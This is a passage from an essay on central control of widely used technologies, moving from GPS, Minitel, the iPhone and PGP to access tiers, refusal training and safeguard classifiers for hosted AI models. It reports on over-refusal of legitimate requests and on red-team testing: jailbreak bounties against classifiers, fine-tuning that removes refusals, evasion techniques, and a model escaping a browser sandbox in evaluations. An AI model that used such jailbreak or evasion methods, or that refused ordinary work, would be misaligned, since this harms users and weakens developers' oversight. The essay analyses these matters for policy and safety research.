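The printing press was decentralised in all three respects wherever the law allowed it. Traditional television put receivers in people's homes, but a few broadcasters chose the programmes and viewers could do little except watch. One company may own an entire electricity grid, but people can invent new appliances that use it without asking the company for permission.

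The dilemma does not need all three at every step. A technology can bring large benefits, as the first premise requires, without being decentralised. For example, a single operator can run a dam that prevents floods in a whole valley. The premise that the benefits need free use requires decentralised use, but it does not require possession unless people have to own the technology to experiment with it. The premise that free use threatens the ruler does not require possession either, because people can organise a protest by telephone without owning the exchange.

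Possession and production matter most for the fourth premise, that restrictions cannot separate good use from bad. A government that wants to stop one use of a printing press has to find the press. If every town has several presses, the government may have to choose between allowing or banning all of them. If a single company runs the technology for everyone, the government can require that company to examine each use, as China did with its blogging services. But if users can easily make or buy a substitute, even a very precise restriction will prevent little harm, because the people it targets will use the substitute.

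However, a controller who holds a technology centrally cannot always block some uses while allowing others. An electricity company can disconnect a house, but it cannot power the lamps and not a printer making illegal leaflets, because it measures only the total current. To restrict selectively, the controller must also be able to observe what people are doing and act on one use at a time.

### Four attempts at central control

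The following technologies were decentralised to different degrees. In each case a government or company tried to keep some control while many people used the technology.

| Technology | Possession | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The US military ran the satellites, and users owned receivers | Only states able to launch many satellites | Open to anyone with a receiver |
| Minitel | The French telephone operator ran the network and lent out terminals | Difficult until the web offered a substitute | Open to companies that the operator connected |
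| iPhone apps | Users owned phones, but Apple decided what software they accepted | Apple, with a few large rivals | Open to developers whose apps Apple approved |
| Strong encryption | Anyone could copy the software | Any competent programmer | Open to anyone with a computer |

From 1990 the US military added errors to the civilian GPS signal, a policy called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons accurately. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers could remove the errors. Sailors and hikers still found the civilian signal useful, so for a decade the military could limit its accuracy without preventing wide use.

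Despite its name, the policy gave every civilian the same errors, because a satellite only transmits and cannot distinguish a fishing boat from an artillery unit. During the Gulf War the military had too few of its own receivers, so it gave its troops civilian ones and had to switch the errors off. Engineers also found that a receiver at a known location could measure the error and transmit a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard set up a network of stations to do this, removing errors that another part of the government had added.

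President Clinton ended the policy of degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000. By then the military could deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict, which harmed civilian users elsewhere far less than degrading it worldwide. The government kept control of the satellites and its separate military signals.

Minitel was a French computer network that opened nationwide in 1982. The state telephone operator lent its customers a small terminal with a screen and a keyboard, carried the traffic and collected the payments. Private companies supplied most of the services. By the late 1990s about 25 million people used it for tasks such as looking up telephone numbers, booking trains and banking.

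Minitel was a centrally run network, but people still found uses for it that the operator had not planned. Users of an early service in Strasbourg turned a messaging function intended for technical help into a way to chat with each other, and chat services, many of them erotic, became very profitable. In 1986 students used Minitel to help coordinate a national strike.

Central control and wide use coexisted for about thirty years, until the operator closed the network in 2012. Most users had already left by then, without needing to break the operator's control, because the web offered more and let anyone publish without a contract with the telephone company.

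Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 without letting outsiders write software that ran directly on it. Hobbyists soon got around the restriction and installed their own programs. In July 2008 Apple opened its App Store with about 500 apps, all of which it had reviewed, and within a decade there were around two million. Apple evidently valued other people's inventions, as the dilemma would predict, but it did not have to give up control to get them.

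*Dr. Generative* (2010), a review by James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm, describes the Apple II as the hero of Zittrain's story and the iPhone as the villain. The App Store's growth suggests that a tethered appliance can be far more generative than Zittrain feared. But Apple's control has had political consequences. In 2017 it removed many virtual private network apps from its Chinese store, and in 2019 it removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to follow police movements. Nobody can count the apps that developers never wrote because they expected Apple to refuse them.

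Apple has kept its control for eighteen years, and iPhones are very widely used. Governments have weakened that control more than users have. Since March 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, although Apple still carries out basic checks on the apps.

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. US law treated such software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, his supporters had the code published as a book, which people could legally take abroad, scan and turn back into software.

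The government also tried a more selective approach, proposing the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but government agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police could listen with legal authority. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the mechanism that identified the key. Few people bought devices with the chip, and buyers could get encryption without government access elsewhere.

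The export rules still slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they also left legitimate customers insecure. Companies often sold foreign customers software limited to 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in about eight days by trying the possibilities on a collection of ordinary computers. A 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. The government largely relaxed the rules in January 2000, under pressure from companies that wanted secure online trade and faced foreign competitors.

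Encryption fits the dilemma well, and it was the only one of these technologies that ordinary people could both possess and produce. The other three combined central control with wide use for ten to thirty years. Four examples cannot establish a general law, and neither Apple nor the French and American governments would have faced a revolution if their controls had failed. But the examples are enough to reject the decentralisation premise in its broad form, because they show that a technology can be very useful without the public holding copies of its most important part.

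### Whether AI centralises information again

If Fukuyama was right that information technology spread power because it did not reward economies of scale, a technology that does reward them might concentrate power. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares today's AI systems with the computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM. Many people on the left hated those computers and associated them with the military. A group of Californian enthusiasts wanted computers to liberate people, which required small, cheap machines. Their movement led to the Apple II.

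Barak thinks AI is currently becoming more centralised. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data, so companies build ever larger data centres. He worries that the few organisations able to afford them could capture all the economic value. But he does not think this is inevitable, since legislators and the public can choose to give up some efficiency or safety for more individual freedom.

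Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studied China's internet censors, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026) that AI has brought a "re-centralization of information", though she does not know how long it will last. A few companies have the best models, and everyone seems to go to them for answers. She compared this to when Americans relied on a handful of television channels, which governments and other powerful groups could easily influence. China can likewise block ChatGPT and control the domestic models that most of its people use instead. Roberts's co-author Jennifer Pan added that whoever controls a small number of models would have great influence if people used them both to produce information and to learn about the world.

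The comparison is accurate about ownership, since viewers did not own the broadcasting stations and users of hosted models do not own the servers, but it is less accurate about use. A television channel sent everyone the same programme, whereas a model writes a different answer to each request, which may be for help with a tax form or for a play about a corrupt mayor. Pan and Roberts both expect AI to increase the amount of information in circulation, so a few models could supply information to millions of people who disagree with each other.

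Yet this difference also lets the operator of a hosted model receive each request and change the answer for one person or one subject. A broadcaster in the 1960s could cancel a programme for everyone but could not see what a viewer said about it afterwards. Hosted AI can therefore permit much more varied use than television did while allowing much finer control.

How much this matters politically depends on who has the power. Benkler (2006) notes in *The Wealth of Networks* that in the age of mass media, authoritarian states controlled the press and broadcasting, while democracies had private media or state broadcasters with varying degrees of independence. Similar technology gave rulers very different amounts of control. The number of AI models is therefore a poor guide to government control unless we also know whether their owners can refuse a government's demands.

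The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that democracies outperformed dictatorships in the twentieth century because they spread decisions among many people and institutions, while no central office could process all the information needed to run a modern economy. AI could turn dictatorships' concentration of information from a handicap into an advantage, since machine-learning systems generally work better with more data. For instance, a government that ignored privacy and collected the medical and genetic records of a billion people might do better research than one that had partial records of a million.

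Harari challenges the premise that AI's benefits depend on free use. If Harari is right, a ruler who restricts citizens' use of AI may lose little, because the state can obtain the main benefits itself. Roberts mainly argues that central possession makes restrictions easier to enforce, which would be true even if free use remained very valuable.

His argument is strongest when the goal is clear and the difficulty is processing the data, as when researchers look for genes associated with a disease. It is weaker when people first have to discover what would be useful. A central computer could have a record of every sale a bakery has made but not the baker's idea for a new kind of loaf. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes a similar point about medicine. Oncologists create much of the knowledge about how AI should be used to treat cancer while using AI in their work, so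 they couldn't simply hand it all to a central regulator.

The same essay rejects the idea that communities could avoid dependence on large companies by building their own small models. It cites Karl Marx's objection to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the process itself has to be centralised. The essay instead proposes dispersing power over how models are used. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge doctors more if they ignored professional standards. They could do this without a copy of the model's weights, but only if they were free to displease the developer or the state, which an authoritarian ruler might not allow.

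The history of computing is also a reason to doubt that AI will stay centralised. People began to have computers at home once microchips became cheap enough, although mainframes had once seemed the natural form of computing. Even before that, people could use some centrally held computers freely. From 1964, students at Dartmouth College shared one large computer through separate terminals, wrote their own programs and played games on it. This resembled a hosted model, except that the students could program the machine.

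Many people came to own personal computers, but central machines remained useful. Banks kept their mainframes, and companies later moved much of their computing back to data centres. A person could own a computer as capable as an old mainframe while large organisations had far more powerful ones. If AI follows the same course, people may run models at home that match today's best while developers still control the best models of that time. Whether this would end central control depends on which abilities developers want to restrict, because a lead in the newest abilities doesn't help them control older ones that have already spread.

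### When only the copies are centralised

When a company hosts a model, it can keep the weights while millions of people decide what to ask. Unlike a government dealing with PGP, the company does not have to choose between letting copies out for good and trying to keep them from everyone, because it can allow a use and later stop it.

The ability to stop harmful uses after they appear is especially valuable for uses that nobody has foreseen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 100 new uses for a model over a year. Of these, 95 are harmless and bring a benefit of 1 each, while 5 are harmful and do 10 units of harm each, spread evenly over the year. If the developer forbids every use it has not approved, the net benefit is 0. If it releases the weights, it cannot stop any use, and the net benefit is 95 − 50 = 45. If it allows new uses but detects and stops each harmful one after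 a month, the net benefit is 95 − 50/12, or about 91.

The result changes if harm comes suddenly. Suppose that one of the 5 harmful uses causes a loss of 200 on the first day and the others are as before. Allowing new uses and stopping the harmful ones after a month then gives 95 − 40/12 − 200, or about −108, so forbidding all new uses is better. Withdrawing permission can limit continuing harms such as spam, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. However, if a developer can tell which field a request belongs to, it can forbid unfamiliar uses in a dangerous field and allow them in others.

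A developer that holds the weights still has limited knowledge of how people use the model. It receives a user's request but not the intention behind it, and it does not see what the user does with the answer. For example, someone who asks for help writing a leaflet can print it and hand it out in the street without the developer seeing. A developer that holds the weights can therefore control use selectively, but only to the extent that it can recognise a forbidden use from the request, the answer and whatever it knows about the user.

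Competing producers limit how long such control can last. Roberts notes that competition between AI companies may increase, and users who can get an equally good model elsewhere don't have to defeat the restrictions on this one. France's telephone operator controlled Minitel until it closed the network, but by then most of its customers were using the web.

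## Controlling who may use a hosted model

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave that name to the practice of letting people use a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane suggested that developers treat AI software as a tool people use remotely, and not only as information to share. The aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely while still letting people use the safe ones.

The developer has to limit what people do with the model and stop them from removing the limits. Shevlane thought structured access was most effective through a cloud service, because users cannot take apart or alter software they do not have. The developer can also withdraw permission it has already given.

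### How developers check and limit their users

The basic tool is a list of approved accounts. Programmers who build on OpenAI's models name the model they want in each request. One of these names gives access to the company's most advanced cybersecurity models, and according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, an account needs separate approval to use it. The server can therefore reject a request from an unapproved account before the model runs.

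Customers usually have to prove who they are to get onto such a list. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the procedure for security professionals who want looser safeguards. An individual shows a passport or another physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. A thief could still steal a vetted person's account, so OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, to log in with a hardware key. A thief with only the password would lack this small physical device.

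Because a passport does not show what its owner intends to do, Anthropic asks for more evidence from firms that want to practise attacks, as penetration testers do when they try to break into a client's systems with permission. An established firm can show, for example, a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a document from a recent job.

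Developers also exclude whole regions. Anthropic can ban accounts that try to connect from places it does not serve, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. A server can estimate a user's location from their network address, although a virtual private network can hide that address. Location also does not establish nationality, so when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, a location check would have let in a French citizen in California and blocked an American in Paris.

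After admitting a customer, the developer can monitor how they use the model. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative that would run the same automated checks on records stored in the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts the company considers risky. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees them breaking its policies.

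Developers also need to limit fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, because it may undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of them. The figure rose only to 2.0% when OpenAI removed the separate guardrails around the model, as it does for vetted members, but a version trained to refuse less complied with 95.0%. OpenAI had full access to the weights when it trained that version, so the result does not prove that a customer could do the same through a restricted interface. Still, a developer that let unvetted customers train its model freely would be taking a considerable risk.

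Finally, a developer can sort approved customers into tiers. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of loosened safeguards with three:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
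| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Members of all three tiers can use the same models, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Anthropic still forbids some uses, such as extortion and election interference, for everyone. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access, so a Brazilian power company that applied would depend on the judgment of a foreign company and a foreign government.

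### Who got the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with access to the model could have found and exploited such flaws before anyone fixed them.

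The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It chose those that build or maintain software that many others depend on. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes them as organisations where a successful attack would be catastrophic. Ordinary customers and most of the security industry had no access, although volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through another scheme.

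On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Around the same time, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the general public because it lacked safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse.

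A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with new safeguards, and gave its partners the less restricted Mythos 5. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Anyone could now use Fable 5 for most purposes, but users still needed an invitation to use a model of this class at full strength for security work.

Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. The October tiers cover Mythos 5.1. Individual researchers may apply for Defense Access, while Glasswing partners moved straight into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.2 to vetted security professionals and life scientists, with a separate verification programme for the scientists. The public version, Fable 5.2, uses the same underlying model.

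OpenAI admitted many more people early on, though to a less capable model. In April it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* (ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app) describes an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted to rely on identity checks with objective criteria to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access.

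OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

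OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account complete control. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, and began releasing it two days later.

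OpenAI restricted the release in two ways. It gave Astra to organisations in the Daybreak programme first, and paying ChatGPT customers and programmers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay annoyed users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for it. However, waiting a few days does most people very little harm.

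The restriction on Astra's full cybersecurity abilities had no fixed end. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, and planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak. The testers included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the organisations with the greatest need or its best customers.

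Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also offers early access to advanced models to what the company calls high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the first members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

### What exclusion costs

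Most people outside these tiers lose little in their everyday work, and an accountant or a novelist would probably never notice a difference. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The gap comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

The burden falls mainly on people whose work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models and had to get approval, use a weaker tool or do the work by hand. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early-access customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete some tasks that its predecessors had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its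 announcement, so it is not evidence of a typical gain. But if customers with access regularly gain even a fraction of that, competitors without it will struggle to keep up.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large companies can afford to lobby and are more likely to have the certificates and security controls that the October tiers require. Red Team Access, for instance, requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These conditions make theft and misuse harder, but a bank can meet them more easily than two people who test local shops' websites.

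Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it has refused. That number matters because even a check that is right nine times out of ten can refuse far more honest applicants than harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them intend harm. A check that catches 90% of the harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones would turn away 90 harmful applicants and 990 honest ones, or eleven honest people for each harmful one. It would also admit ten harmful applicants.

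Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those 90 people would have done. Refusing 990 researchers is justified if several of the 90 could have shut down a power grid, but not if they could only have defaced a few websites. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which reduces the harm of a wrong refusal but also gives dishonest applicants another chance.

Individual experiences can be much better than this example suggests. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher reports that Claude's safeguards blocked their work one morning and that Anthropic approved their application the same afternoon. That was a single case from the programme's first weeks, before it included Mythos. Individuals still cannot apply for Red Team Access, however good their record.

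Outside researchers can also examine a developer's claims. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argued that structured access for academics would let more people, including social scientists and ethicists, evaluate companies' models independently. It also warned that access programmes could entrench inequalities among researchers, and recommended standard procedures for granting access. When each company writes its own procedures, it decides who may look for faults in its product.

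Access rules can also prevent uses that nobody has thought of yet. Applicants to Anthropic's programme must describe how they will use the model, which they cannot do for uses they have not yet invented. Once admitted, they may work on their own organisation's systems and, within the programme's rules, independently look for and report flaws in other organisations' software. But Anthropic must approve each service or product they want to offer customers. It accepts applications for services in which the member's staff do the work and the customer receives a finished result. It also considers defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

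VisiCalc's developers needed no such approval from Apple. A developer could not offer the public a tutor for security students built on the loosened model, even if Anthropic considered the idea harmless. The developer could still build the tutor on Fable, which would decline some of the students' questions. Some unforeseen uses are therefore lost, mostly in the restricted fields, and nobody can measure the loss.

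### Depending on one supplier's permission

Customers of a hosted model can also lose access through no fault of their own. According to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*, Anthropic received the US government's order of 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Companies that resold Fable 5 had to cut off access too. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told programmers using the model through its service that Vercel did not know if or when access would return.

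The suspension of Fable lasted about 18 days. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, five days before the public regained Fable. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad. A foreign water company could therefore wait longer than an American one for reasons unrelated to its need or conduct, even though Anthropic had chosen it because an attack on it would be catastrophic.

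The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. The same order a year later would have harmed companies that had built products around the model. Businesses can protect themselves by designing their software to work with several suppliers, but a second supplier helps little if it is subject to the same government.

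Anthropic feared the order would set a precedent. It warned that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Market Realist, *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a government that recalled models for narrow jailbreaks would have to recall all of them.

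The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models for testing before release. Earlier testing may make another sudden suspension less likely, since officials would find problems sooner, but it also lets them object before the public has seen the model.

### Whether tiers widen safe use

Supporters of tiered access compare it with keeping the model from everyone. If a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to release without restrictions, they argue, then giving it to vetted defenders and offering the public a restricted version are both gains. Anthropic defends Fable's broad safeguards in this way. It knew they would frustrate users but accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available.

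Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives this argument some support. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and released a model of that class only when it had safeguards it trusted. It then widened access in steps, from about 50 organisations to about 200, and later to individuals who pass an identity check. It also lowered the price per million input tokens (the small pieces into which a model splits text) from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

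People without access can also benefit from the work of those who have it. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers repaired the flaw, which protects everyone who installs the update.

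This benefit is limited, partly because a partner that scans the Linux kernel does not scan the booking system that a hospital wrote for itself. Somebody also has to repair the flaws that partners find and install the repairs. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

The claim that the model would otherwise reach nobody is harder to support, because companies have strong commercial reasons to sell their best models. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and Axios points out that selective access lets both companies earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous for general sale. Without tiers, a developer might have released a restricted model a few months later, or a less restricted one under pressure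 from a rival. Tiers look much less beneficial if the alternative is a short delay rather than permanent secrecy.

Access tiers are also difficult to keep secure. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026) reports that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was offering it only to selected partners. We cannot tell how serious this was without knowing who they were or what they did. Anthropic still held the weights, so it could in principle cut off any intruder it found, but it could not take back what the intruder had already learned.

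Developers also have to extend the restrictions to more models over time. On the CVE Rediscovery test, Anthropic's general model Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% without safeguards, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, a restricted model released weeks earlier. Anthropic's tiers began with Mythos and now also cover Opus and Sonnet, its less expensive lines.

How much a defender gains from a place in a tier depends heavily on when they get it. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. If the prediction is right, the launch partners had 8 to 14 months to prepare. Independent researchers, who could first apply for Mythos through the verification programme on 6 October, had 2 to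 8 months.

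## Controlling what a model produces

Most users of a hosted model will never apply for a special access tier, so the developer has to offer them a model that withholds dangerous help and gives everything else. Developers try to remove only the narrow range of dangerous outputs in four ways. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run safeguard classifiers alongside it, remove dangerous material from its training data, or pass flagged requests to a weaker model.

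### Training a model to refuse

During post-training, a developer can give the model dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. The developer also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, and rewards the model for answering. This training changes the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text, so that it is far more likely to answer a request for a nerve agent recipe with a refusal than with the recipe.

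Trained refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but they are weak against people who try to get round them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model on jailbreak attempts in a field where it should have refused. With only its trained refusals, the model refused 14% of the attempts. It would presumably refuse much more often if people asked directly.

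The training also leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who have a model's weights can consistently undo existing protections of this kind within a few hundred steps of further training.

The main drawback is over-refusal, in which a model refuses legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones. In cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off varies between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests well while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often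 than other recent Claude models.

Over-refusal is hard to measure because current models do so well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of these requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused almost three quarters of the over-refusal. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because few of their requests resemble harmful ones.

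Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. When they search for stock refusal phrases in that study's wider collection, they count GPT-5 mini as refusing 32.8% of requests. The rate falls to 20.9% when they judge the whole answer, because the model often begins with an apology and then helps. For Opus 5, the phrase search misses some refusals because the model words them conversationally, so it finds a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% when researchers judge the whole answer.

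There is less evidence on scientific work. Developers advertise lower false-refusal rates with each generation of models, but *RefusalBench* (2026) points out that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific tasks. It compares 19 models on harmless prompts drawn from a database of human drug targets and riskier ones drawn from a protein database that includes pathogen proteins. A low refusal rate alone does not show which model is best, because a model that answered everything, including requests for help with a weapon, would have the lowest rate.

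### Safeguard classifiers

To build their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safeguards then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known jailbreak styles, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

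They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. As the model writes, the answer classifier repeatedly estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for success. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The researchers considered universal jailbreaks the most dangerous kind because a novice making a weapon would need many correct answers and could not check them. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

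That version also refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so the researchers built a less strict one. It stopped over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for trained refusals. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The attackers never faced this version, so their 3,000 hours of attacks are not evidence about it.

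*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made three changes to the design. One classifier now reads the answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless without the question. A first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so running it takes almost no extra compute.

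The following table gives their results. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computing, relative to the old design | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
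| Final version, with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham's team rebuilt the old design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that improvement. The new design reduces computation much more. If the old design added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the final version would add less than 1%.

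The gain in protection is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found one high-risk flaw in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 such flaws on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is about 12%. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that had no probe, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

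An attacker who gets past a classifier may also get worse help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two evasion techniques affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers were not reassured, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce performance less.

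### When nearly all requests are harmless

As with vetting applicants, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if harmful cases are rare. Suppose users send 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the legitimate ones. It raises 90 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 557 is genuine.

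This classifier is still very selective, since it stops 90% of the unwanted use and only 0.05% of the wanted use. Whether its mistakes matter depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Withholding one answer from each of 50,000 users is a small nuisance, but closing all their accounts would be a scandal. Having employees review each alarm for five minutes would take more than 4,000 hours.

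The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whose requests are blocked. Suppose that 500,000 of the legitimate requests concern biology and that all the false alarms are among them. The developer could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 0.05% even though one in ten legitimate biology requests is blocked.

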